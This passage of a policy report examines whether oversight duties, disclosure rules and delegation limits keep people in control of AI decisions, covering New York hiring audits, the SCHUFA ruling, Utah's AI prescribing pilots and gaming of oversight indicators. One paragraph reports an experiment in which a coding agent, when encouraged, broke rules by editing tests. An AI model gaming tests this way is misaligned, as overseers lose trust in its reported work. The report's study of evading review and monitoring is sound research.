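### Which links failed, and why

| Link | What researchers and auditors found | Judgement |
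|---|---|---|
| Employers publish audits | 18 of 391 did, and nobody knows how many had to | Undecided, though some employers are in breach |
| The city corrects violations | It found one problem where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 | Implementation failure |
| Applicants find the audits | Trained students struggled to | Partly an implementation failure, because some employers ignored the rule on clear posting |
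| Applicants understand them | Reports gave figures with little explanation, as the law allows | Theory failure, on the researchers' reading |
| The figures describe the employer's own hiring | Pooled data, random test scores and the median cut-off can all prevent this | Theory failure, because most of these practices are legal |
| Applicants act on what they learn | They have no general right to a human alternative | Probably a theory failure, but nobody in these studies followed real applicants |
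| Employers respond | A few reportedly gave up their tools | Some support, though not for a response to applicants' choices |

The theory failures would remain even if every employer complied. They are evidence against the expectation that applicants will use audits to choose employers, but weaker evidence against the idea that publication exposes employers to lawyers, journalists and regulators, who can interpret an impact ratio and have more power than applicants to act on it. Enforcing the duty to publish would test this second idea, which may be more promising, given that Massachusetts water suppliers improved even though their customers could hardly leave.

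The city could resolve much of the uncertainty by inspecting a random sample of employers that have posted nothing. Suppose it inspected 100 of the 373 in the Cornell sample and found that 30 used a tool the law covers. That would suggest that the law covers about 112 of the 373, which would make the compliance rate roughly 14% (18 out of 130). Changing the law would be a more lasting solution. Wright and colleagues propose applying it to any system that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer claims to give the result. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool.

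A study the city has already ordered will not settle these questions. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires the city's technology department to examine how algorithmic tools affect employees, including in hiring, and to collect their feedback. But the law covers city employees, not applicants to private firms, and sets no deadline for the study. Another bill, Introduction 161, would require city agencies to report on how AI affects their staff, according to The Chief's *Bill would study effects of AI on public-sector workers* (2026).

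### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 contains the AI Act's main disclosure duties towards the public. It has applied since 2 August 2026, well before the Act's oversight duty takes effect. Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

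Four months is too short to judge whether these duties change what people or companies do, but their wording already suggests where problems may arise. A notice at the start of a chat is much easier to find than an audit in a page footer. The duty for published text, however, is open to null compliance, because a reader can't tell whether an unlabelled news article was written by a journalist, drafted by AI and reviewed by an editor, or published in breach of the law. The exemption also depends on human review, which may be only a formality.

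Acting on the information may be as hard as in New York. A customer who learns that she is talking to a chatbot gains little influence if the company offers no human to talk to, and Article 50 gives her no right to a human reply. An evaluator could record how many customers ask for a person after seeing the notice, how many reach one, and how often that person changes the outcome.

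## Do limits on delegation keep decisions with people?

An organisation can meet an oversight duty or a disclosure rule and still leave most of a decision to AI. Delegation limits are meant to prevent this, and governments have tried three forms. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bans significant decisions made by software alone. In California, only licensed professionals may decide that an insurer will not pay for care on grounds of medical necessity. Utah lets an AI system prescribe under close supervision, which the state can relax in stages.

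Each form depends on a chain of steps between the legal limit and a decision that a person actually shapes.

| Limit | Steps | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban on solely automated decisions** | The organisation puts a person in the process. She sees the facts and forms a view. If she disagrees with the software, the result changes | The person does more than pass on the software's result |
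| **Decision reserved for a professional** | The insurer sends the case to a qualified reviewer. She reads the patient's records and applies her own judgement. The insurer issues her decision | She reads the records before she signs |
| **Staged permission** | Physicians check the AI's early decisions. The checks reveal its errors. The state then relaxes supervision, keeps it or ends the trial | The early checks would reveal a serious problem if there were one |

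### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid, because an employer or bank could have someone approve each result without looking at it.

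The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a negative assessment of her. SCHUFA told her the score but withheld the weights behind it as a trade secret, and argued that its clients made the actual decisions. A bank employee had formally made the final refusal, according to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*.

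The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. They reasoned that otherwise the agency could avoid Article 22 because the lender issued the refusal, and the applicant could not learn the reasons from the lender, which generally did not know them. The ruling makes influence matter more than formal authority, at least where one company scores people and another decides.

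It also turns a legal question into an empirical one. The conclusion rests on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* explains that national courts must establish the score's role case by case.

A high refusal rate does not by itself show how much the score determines decisions. If a bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores, its staff may never look beyond the score, or they may read every file and nearly always agree with it. An evaluator could check low-scoring applicants whose files contain a good reason to ignore the score, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. If staff refuse 98% of these applicants too, the score determines the decision. If they refuse only 30%, the staff have real influence. When such files are rare, the overall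 refusal rate would be almost the same in both cases.

Courts and regulators have since applied the ruling:

- In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on a complainant's score for use in automated decisions unless the complainant consents, according to datenschutz notizen.
- A court in Bamberg ruled in March 2025 that an earlier SCHUFA scoring system was unlawful, and a Bremen court also ruled against automated scores that harm the person scored, as IamExpat's *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports.
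- A court in Wiesbaden required SCHUFA to explain how it had used a person's data, relying on a CJEU judgment of February 2025. According to PPC Land, it rejected a regulator's view that SCHUFA could keep this information secret for competitive reasons.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice may take a narrower view. Ad Hoc News (2026) reports that at a hearing in June 2026, the court's judges signalled that calculating a score is not necessarily an automated decision. This view is preliminary, and a ruling is due in October. It is compatible with the CJEU's position that the answer depends on how the lender uses the score.

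These cases give people more information and a better chance of challenging a score, but they don't show whether bank staff changed more decisions as a result. A lender could respond by having someone examine each application, or by asking applicants to consent to an automated decision. Someone who needs a phone contract will probably consent. She still has a right to human intervention, but she has to know about it and ask for it. An evaluator should therefore count how many people ask, and how often the reviewer changes the result.

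### Doctors who sign without reading

Reserving a decision for a professional avoids the argument over what "solely" means. The professional must decide, and she can lose her licence for serious misconduct. But an insurer can still design her job so that she has no time to exercise judgement.

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna would accept for it, and doctors then signed denials for the mismatches in batches. Cigna disputed the account, saying the process sped up payment for routine procedures and did not prevent care, because patients had already received it.

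The doctors signed the denials without opening the patients' files. The software was a simple matching program, so the problem did not depend on advanced AI or on a persuasive explanation that misled them. Many states already expected an insurer's doctors to examine records before denying a claim. Where the law required this, signing denials without doing so was an implementation failure. If a law requires only that a doctor make the decision, the same practice would be a theory failure.

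California's rule that software must not "supplant" the professional's decision requires more than the professional's signature, but regulators need evidence to enforce it. They could start with the time reviewers spend on each file and the share of denials overturned after patients appeal. Nobody appears to have published these figures for California from before and after the law, so its effect on reviewers' influence remains unknown.

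Doctors sometimes sign with little review even when no insurer is trying to save money. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), clinicians in the United States often approve ordinary prescription renewals from a queue without closely examining recent test results, though the office admits that precise national data are lacking. If the office is right, handing renewals to AI removes less human judgement than the law as written suggests, and an evaluator who assumes that doctors used to read every file will overstate the loss.

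The memorandum concerns Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions in a Utah pilot. In the pilot's later phases the AI will decide independently, but the record will still list a Doctronic physician as the prescriber, according to Drug Topics (2026). This keeps someone answerable for mistakes, but anyone who uses prescription records to count human decisions will wrongly include the AI's.

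### Staged permission in Utah

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports. Supervision loosens in three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) adds that two physicians do this independently.
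2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician checks only a sample. Bruce describes a weekly sample, while ABC News, drawing on the company's announcement, gives 10% of prescriptions each month. A physician also reviews every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has referred to a person.

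To move up a stage, Nolla must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and obtain the state's written approval. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

If the pilot goes well, physicians will influence fewer and fewer individual prescriptions. People would still decide which drugs the AI may prescribe, whether to relax supervision and whether to end the trial. Staged permission can preserve human influence at that level only if officials learn about problems and are willing to act on them.

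The Doctronic pilot offers some early evidence. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for its suspension. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and noted that the board had only an advisory role. Two weeks later, after members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns in public, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed tighter conditions. The AI would no longer renew flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and would have to ask patients taking certain blood thinners about signs of bleeding before each refill. Although the board members could not stop the pilot, they appear to have helped change its terms.

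According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state after about three months. The office also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A physician still had to authorise every renewal, so the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of how safe the AI would be without that authorisation.

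### How much evidence does each loosening need?

A short run without errors is weak evidence that errors are rare. If a proportion p of prescriptions are wrong and errors are independent, the chance of finding none in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 100 cases | Chance of no errors in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |

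These figures assume one prescription per patient and a reviewer who catches every error. If the true error rate were 1%, perfect reviewers would have a 37% chance of reporting no errors in 100 cases, while two physicians who together caught 64% of errors would have a 53% chance.

When reviewers find no errors in n cases, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, the approximate upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. That is 3% after 100 cases and 0.6% after 500. According to Fortune (2026), Doctronic planned to have a doctor review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, which would give a limit of 1.2% for each category if the doctor found no errors. This is more demanding than using one pooled total, in which hundreds of easy cases could hide errors in an unusual group of patients.

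While physicians review prescriptions beforehand, they can stop a bad one before anyone takes it. Before letting them review up to a week afterwards, the state needs to know how often errors occur, how much harm a week's use could cause and whether a correction would reach the patient in time. Four weeks may also be too short for some harms to appear. An error that seriously harms one patient in 1,000 would probably harm nobody in the first 100, so the target of no serious adverse events is easy to meet at that point even if the risk is unacceptable.

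Before replacing full review with a sample, the state needs to be confident that the AI's error rate is low and will stay low. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 are wrong. A random 10% sample would contain one of those errors on average, with about a 35% chance of containing none. Sampling can reveal a large increase in errors within a month, but could take many months to confirm a rise from 1% to 2%. A software update would also weaken the earlier evidence, so the state could require full review again for the first few hundred cases after each update.

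A more serious weakness of the 95% agreement target is that careless physicians make it easier to reach. Suppose 10% of the AI's prescriptions are wrong. Physicians who catch every error and never object to a correct prescription agree with the AI 90% of the time, so the AI misses the target. If they catch only half the errors, they agree 95% of the time, and the AI meets it. If they sign everything, agreement is 100%. To prevent this, physicians could decide a random share of cases before seeing the AI's proposal. The state could also run seeded-error tests, which check whether physicians catch errors deliberately added to the AI's proposals.

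The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's output causes. This gives the company a financial reason to look for errors that the state's targets might miss.

### Can people still decide unaided?

All three limits assume that people can do the work when the law requires it, or take it back if the AI fails. The best-known evidence that AI may weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In the three months before, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer,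 in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may have become less attentive when the AI was off, but the study can't establish this. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the patients before and after were different people. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382 once those with AI were included, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. But Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College London, argued in a commentary published with the study that the result should temper enthusiasm for adopting such tools quickly.

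Another figure from the study supports Osmani's caution. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also lower than before its introduction. Such tools have generally raised detection in randomized trials, so the patients or the working conditions had probably changed as well. Lost skill could still explain part of the fall. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to keep working without AI, then test both groups unaided on the same images.

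Under a delegation limit, the risk that people lose the skill to decide without AI depends on how much unaided practice they keep. Physicians who check Nolla's prescriptions can keep treating acne patients elsewhere. The California law allows a reviewer to see the software's recommendation in every case, so she could hold the exclusive right to decide for years while gradually losing the ability to decide well without the software. Staffing may become a problem before skill does. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use its system in the first year. If Utah ended the pilot then, those patients would need clinicians with time to see them.

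### Where does stopping an AI agent change the outcome?

A prescription is a single decision, but an AI agent carries out a task in many steps and may make dozens of small decisions before anyone sees a result. A law that reserved every decision for a person would make the agent useless, so legislators need to know which ones are worth reserving.

*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) proposes an experiment to measure whether reviewing an agent's actions helps it complete tasks. Each time the agent is about to take an action of a chosen kind, such as cancelling a customer's order, a computer randomly decides whether a reviewer checks the action first or the agent goes ahead without review. The computer makes a new random choice at each later decision, and the researchers record whether the whole task succeeded. Because only chance determines which actions are reviewed,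 a large enough difference in success between reviewed and unreviewed cancellations can be attributed to the review.

In symbols, the effect at one decision is

b(h; π) = E[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | h]

Here h is everything recorded so far, Y is the final outcome, 1 means review and 0 means no review. π is the rule that governs later reviews, and it can change the answer considerably. Suppose an agent opens the wrong customer's account in 10% of tasks, and a review now or at one later step would always catch the mistake. If nobody will review the later step, a review now raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. If the later step has a 50% chance of review, a review now adds only 5 points, because the later review would have caught half the mistakes anyway.

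Sawarni and colleagues also estimate what would happen under a standing policy, such as reviewing every cancellation and nothing else. A policy's effect can differ from the sum of the separate effects, because an early correction changes what the agent does next. In simulated customer service, they estimated the gains from nine such policies using 2,280 randomized runs, then tried each policy directly in 456 new runs. All nine estimates were positive under both methods, and for eight policies the direct result fell within the confidence interval of the original estimate.

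The value of review depended heavily on which actions were reviewed. On a simulated phone, reviewing all actions involving time and calculations raised the score by 1.8 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Reviewing only the step that builds a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points. This suggests that a narrow limit could achieve more per review than a broad one. But the estimate needs a new test because the researchers examined 49 groups of actions in that experiment, and some would stand out by chance.

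The same approach can show when an agent is easiest to lead astray. In a coding test, researchers randomly gave an agent either neutral feedback or a message encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The message raised the rate of violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points when only one attempt was left. A person might therefore do more good by watching an agent near the end of a failing task than by checking on it at regular intervals.

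The reviewer in the customer service and phone experiments was a more powerful AI model, so the results do not yet show what a human reviewer would add. The method also assumes that a review in one task doesn't affect other tasks, but an officer who has just checked forty actions may tire and pay less attention to the next one. Evaluators could reduce this problem by fixing each reviewer's workload and randomizing at the reviewer level. They would also need to record whether the reviewer changed the action.

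Utah could use a simple version in the second stage of the Nolla pilot. Physicians would approve a random half of the prescriptions in advance and review the rest afterwards, as planned. The state could then compare how many patients in each group were still using an unsuitable treatment a month later. With about 400 patients, this comparison could not detect rare harms, but it could show whether approval in advance changes what patients take.

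## What happens when the indicator becomes the goal?

Nolla's target in Utah is 95% agreement between its AI and physicians, which is easiest to reach if the physicians stop checking the AI's work. Other indicators of human influence can fail in a similar way once someone's job, budget or licence depends on them. This is called goal displacement, where people pursue the indicator instead of the purpose it was meant to track.

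In a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, the sociologist Robert Merton described goal displacement, in which officials may come to treat following a rule as the goal and lose sight of the purpose it serves. Peter Blau's 1955 study of two American government agencies showed that statistics can have the same effect. One of them, a public employment office, judged its interviewers by how many interviews they held. James R. Martin, an emeritus professor who runs a website on management accounting, writes in a summary of the early research that the interviewers hurried and placed very few applicants in jobs.

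### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and falsification

Suppose the benefits agency starts judging its officers by how long they keep each file open, and expects ten minutes. Goal displacement occurs if the officers then aim for ten minutes instead of trying to find errors.

Goodhart's law concerns a figure's value as evidence once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British attempts to control inflation through money supply targets, concluded that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes" (quoted in Bevan and Hood, 2006, *What's Measured Is What Matters*). In the benefits office, a long review is no longer a sign of careful reading.

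The psychologist Donald Campbell added that the work itself suffers. *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (Austin, 1996) quotes his law that heavy use of an indicator tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". For example, officers who keep every simple file open for ten minutes make claimants wait longer.

Falsification is simpler. Someone edits the log, and neither the officers' aims nor their work has to change.

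Bayes' rule shows why an indicator loses value as evidence when it becomes a target. In an invented example, an override rate of at least 10% is 60% likely if officers use their own judgement and 20% likely if they don't. Seeing such a rate raises an evaluator's confidence that officers use their own judgement from 50% to 75%. The agency then makes 10% a minimum and disciplines anyone who misses it. Almost all officers now reach it, whether or not they use their own judgement, so the same rate might raise her confidence only to 51%, no more than the compliance report did in the earlier example.

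### How a good figure comes to mean little

The most common mechanism is that effort moves to whatever managers count. Suppose an officer has 12 minutes per file. She spends r minutes reading it and w minutes writing reasons that will convince her manager, and the chance that she gets a wrongful refusal corrected for good is

chance = r × w / 72

If she spends six minutes reading and six writing reasons, the chance of a correction is 50%. If the agency counts only reading time and she switches to nine minutes of reading and three of writing, the indicator rises by half and the chance falls to 37.5%. If she reads for all 12 minutes and writes no reasons, the indicator reaches its maximum and she corrects nothing. Austin makes the same point about Blau's employment office, where interviewing applicants was worthless unless somebody also contacted employers.

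Staff can also change how they classify cases. If every refusal needs a review, the agency could avoid some reviews by recording refusals as claims that the applicant "withdrew". Or staff can pick easy cases. Martin's summary includes a law enforcement agency whose investigators had to complete eight cases a month. Towards the end of each month, they chose quick cases and left more urgent ones waiting.

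Managers may then believe the results. The University of Kansas's *Study sheds light on how, why middle managers can coerce employees* (2017) describes research on an organisation whose middle managers made their staff produce the "right" numbers by unethical means. Top managers watched the numbers closely but did not check whether anyone was doing the work behind them. Austin mocks the popular comparison between a manager's statistics and the instruments in a cockpit. He suggests the comparison would be more accurate if gremlins worked the wing flaps and, fearing that the pilot might replace them, also controlled the readings.

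### Targets in the English health service

From 2001, the Department of Health in England gave public healthcare organisations (mostly "trusts") an annual rating of zero to three stars, based on about 50 kinds of target. Under this system, which Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror", managers of badly rated organisations risked public shame and dismissal.

Reported performance improved. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments. By the spring of 2004, only 5.3% did, although more people were using the departments. Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some services reached only 40% in that time, but after the target began to count towards the ratings, even the worst reached nearly 70%.

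Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, so they provide a rough comparison. By March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited over a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. A UK-wide cause is therefore unlikely, though other changes that happened only in England could also explain the difference.

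Some of the reported improvement was false. In a third of ambulance trusts, inspectors found that staff had "corrected" response times to less than eight minutes. In some places the records showed a suspicious spike at exactly eight minutes. The share of calls that trusts classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, which suggests that they applied the definition very differently. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could see them within four hours of entering. Others met a target for finding patients a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

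The most serious harm occurred in work that no target covered. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and the true number was probably higher.

Patients' reports help separate real gains from false ones. In surveys, 69% said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department in 2002/03, and 77% in 2004/05, when the official figure was 96%. Patients may misremember, but the eight-point rise suggests that care got faster, though by less than the official statistics implied. The National Audit Office also found evidence that shorter waits had made patients more satisfied.

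Observers still disagree about how to judge the system. Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an account of Bevan's research by LSE, Bevan's university, says the approach undoubtedly worked and that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". Bevan and Hood are more cautious. They say nobody knows how far gaming offset the improvements, because nobody systematically audited the data, much of which came from the organisations being rated. Both views are compatible with the evidence, since Timmins was writing about waiting times and much of the damage occurred elsewhere. One study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care.

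### How could an agency meet oversight targets and lose influence?

The oversight indicators that regulators recommend have so far mostly served as information. If regulators made them targets, organisations could meet every one while people's influence over AI fell.

| Target | How an organisation could meet it | Has this happened? |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimum override rate** | Officers reverse cases at random | Hypothetical |
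| **Minimum minutes per review** | Officers leave files open while they do something else | Hypothetical |
| **Training completed** | Staff click through slides and never practise finding an error | Hypothetical |
| **Notices posted** | The employer puts the notice where few applicants will look | Partly. Notices in New York were hard to find, but nobody has shown that employers intended this |
| **Audits filed** | The auditor uses data that reveal little about the employer's own hiring | Yes, in New York, where it is mostly legal. Whether employers did it to obtain better figures is unknown |

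A minimum override rate could do the most damage, because it changes decisions. Suppose an AI system recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 20 are wrong. A careful officer reverses 12 of the wrong ones and no correct ones, which leaves 8 errors. Her override rate is 1.2%. The agency then sets a minimum of 5%, so she needs 38 more reversals. If she picks them at random from the remaining 988 cases, she will on average correct about 0.3 errors and create 37.7 new ones. The total rises to about 45 errors, more than twice the 20 there would have been with no review.

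The same minimum could also make her stop too early. If a faulty update made 150 of the 1,000 refusals wrong, an officer aiming for 5% would reach it after 50 reversals and might not look for the other 100. Bevan and Hood call this crowding towards the target a threshold effect. They also describe a ratchet effect, in which managers base next year's target on this year's result, so staff avoid doing too well. An officer who catches an unusual number of errors this year may have to match that number next year, even if better software makes fewer errors.

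An agency can raise its average review time without anyone reading more carefully, by sending fewer cases to review. If half its files take two minutes and half take ten, the average is six. Exempting the short files as "routine" raises the average to ten and halves the number of decisions a person sees.

Training figures have a different weakness because they don't show what officers were taught. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training that includes cases where the AI is known to be wrong. A course that only explained how accurate the system is would produce the same completion rate, but could make officers more willing to defer to it.

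### Usage targets and approval fatigue

No published case from 2025 or 2026 appears to document an organisation gaming override rates or review times, but some companies have recently rewarded employees for another AI-related measure, the number of tokens they use. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, and firms pay for models largely by the token. *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in early 2026 executives in Silicon Valley were promoting high token use as a sign of a strong employee, and that Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded it. Costs rose without a similar rise in productivity.

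*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T then capped their employees' AI use and that Amazon scrapped its usage leaderboard. Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) reports that by October Amazon was warning its engineers against treating AI usage as a performance target. These firms were measuring use, not oversight, so the episode is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that employers can reverse a bad target quickly when it raises their bills. A bad oversight target would not show up on a bill, and the people it harmed might never learn of it.

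The approval rate for AI agents' actions could already mislead in this way. Agents often ask users to approve actions, so a company could truthfully report that a person had approved every important step. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve after repeated requests. This isn't goal displacement, because the cause is the volume of requests rather than a target, but it makes the approval rate misleading in the same way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that review can become reflexive long before any visible failure.

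Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop through training. Developers commonly train models on human feedback. If they counted careless approvals as feedback, they would teach a model that its unchecked actions were correct, and the company's misplaced faith in its own figures would affect how the next system behaves.

### Which defences work?

One common remedy is to use several indicators at once. Random reversals would satisfy a minimum override rate but would also raise the false-alarm rate, so an evaluator who tracked both would notice. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes separate thresholds, so that high accuracy cannot make up for poor human control, and requires evidence such as logs for each score, but the proposal has no results so far. Hospitals gamed the English ratings even though these used about 50 kinds of target, so the number of indicators matters less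 than whether gaming one would worsen another. Separate thresholds also fail some good organisations. An organisation with a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 77% chance of passing all five (0.95⁵).

Unannounced seeded errors are harder to game, because an officer who doesn't know which files are planted has to read them all. The airport results support this up to a point, but officers may learn to recognise the planted files. If they recognise a share g of them and catch a share h of the rest, then

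measured hit rate = g + (1 − g) × h

If officers catch 40% of errors but recognise 30% of the planted files as tests, their measured catch rate is 58%. To prevent this, the agency has to keep writing new, realistic cases. That takes experts' time, and officers spend hours reviewing fictitious claims.

Evaluators can change what they sample to deal with organisations that behave well only when someone is watching. When the English health service measured emergency waiting times over a known period, hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations, according to surveys by the British Medical Association. An agency that reviewed carefully for only one announced week a year would pass every announced inspection, but a check in a randomly chosen week would catch it about 98% of the time. The evaluator should also sample decisions that the indicator ignores. *Data Governance for Generative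 and Agentic AI* recommends auditing some of the cases where reviewers agreed with the AI, and requiring written reasons for agreement as well as disagreement. Reviewers could paste the same reasons every time, though an auditor would probably spot that. Random inspections cost more to organise, and their results vary more from one sample to the next.

Bevan and Hood recommend keeping some details of how monitoring works secret. Their reason is the case of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who killed at least 215 patients. A statistical check run on historical data would have identified him in 1988, but if he had known the threshold, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it. An agency's logs from before a target was announced are therefore among the best data an evaluator can get, and regulators should tell agencies to preserve them.

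The evidence for outside testers is stronger. In 2002 England's Audit Commission made spot checks at 41 hospital trusts and found reporting errors at 19, including deliberate misreporting at three. In New York, the Comptroller's staff found many more problems than the responsible department had. But testers must have no stake in the result, as well as being independent of the organisation. Bevan and Hood point out that Soviet supervisors often went along with false production figures because their own superiors judged them by the same figures. A ministry that has promised the public effective oversight of AI may not want to discover that officers miss most errors. Outside testers also need access to confidential files and enough expertise to judge them.

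It may help to keep data for learning apart from sanctions. Austin distinguishes measurement meant to motivate people from measurement meant to inform. The same log can serve either purpose, so staff have good reason to doubt a manager who promises never to use it against them. A more credible arrangement would give the detailed results to a team with no power over anyone's career and show managers only the totals for each office. But then nobody could act against an officer who approved everything without reading it. A regulator could reduce this problem by punishing offices that refuse tests or falsify data, but not those that score badly. Austin relies on an economic model, published cases and interviews with eight experts on measuring software work, so his argument is plausible but doesn't show how much separation would help in a benefits office.

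The cheapest defence is to ask, at each link in the theory of change, what else could have produced the figure. Bevan and Hood list four situations that look identical when an organisation reports that it has met a target. For an agency that reports reviewing every refusal, they would be:

- Officers review refusals properly and do the rest of their work well.
- They review refusals properly but neglect something that nobody counts, such as helping claimants to find missing documents.
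- They open every file and form no view of their own.
- Some of the reviews never happened, and staff entered them in the log anyway.

An evaluator can then look for evidence to distinguish these, such as complaints from claimants, results on planted errors and records of when each officer was logged in. Writing the list takes an afternoon, but checking it takes much longer, and the list will omit any trick that nobody has thought of.

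These defences put officers under surveillance by recording when they open files, how long they read and which errors they miss. Officers who resent this may put their effort into beating it. Bevan and Hood think random checks, data audits and visits could plausibly reduce gaming, but they don't expect any combination to end it.

### When the theory of change becomes a form

A theory of change helps because it links each indicator to what it is supposed to represent and to what should happen next. If officers spend longer on each file because they are reading more carefully, they should also notice more errors, and more of their reversals should stand. If review times double but nothing later in the chain changes, the evaluator has an early sign that the agency is adding review time without adding scrutiny. The agency can still game a single link, but it is much harder to fake all of them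 consistently.

If a regulator required every agency that uses AI to submit a theory of change, agencies might treat the document as a target and complete it only to comply. In a hypothetical case, a consultant sells a template, the agency fills in the boxes for assumptions and risks, an official confirms that no box is empty, and the people who review claims never see the document. The agency would have met the requirement without anyone thinking about how its oversight works.

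A theory that nobody has changed is one warning sign. Evaluators usually find something to correct, so an agency that has not revised its theory after two years of evidence has either been very lucky or not checked the theory against that evidence. Regulators could ask each agency to name in advance the result that would make it revise a link in its theory, and later to publish both the result and the revision. An agency could also game this requirement by choosing a result that will never occur, but an outside reader is more likely to notice that than a careless assumption deep in a template.

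## Can findings about single rules support claims about society as a whole?

Evidence that an oversight duty changed decisions in twenty benefits offices would not be enough to show that people had kept their influence over the state. That influence also depends on decisions the duty does not cover and on who writes the next rule.

### How local gains can disappear

Activity can move to uses or firms that a rule exempts. If c is the share of decisions that the rule covers, then

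overall influence = c × influence over covered decisions + (1 − c) × influence over the rest

Suppose a rule covers half of all lending decisions, and people have real influence over 40% of the covered decisions and 20% of the rest, or 30% overall. If the rule raises the 40% to 50%, the overall figure should rise to 35%. But if lenders also redesign their systems so that the rule covers only a fifth of decisions, the overall figure falls to 26%, even though a study of covered lenders would find an improvement. Spillovers can also help, for instance when a provider builds a better override for Europe and sells it everywhere.

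Small losses add up across institutions. A family wrongly refused benefits might appeal, complain to an ombudsman or write to an elected representative. If each route has an independent 50% chance of correcting the error, all three fail 12.5% of the time. If all three offices come to rely on AI and each chance drops to 40%, all three fail 21.6% of the time, leaving 73% more families without a remedy.

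Small declines also add up over time. A hit rate that starts at 40% and shrinks by 3% of its value each year will be about 22% after twenty years. To detect the first year's drop, an evaluator would need about 26,000 known errors in each period, by the formula used earlier for the AI Act baseline.

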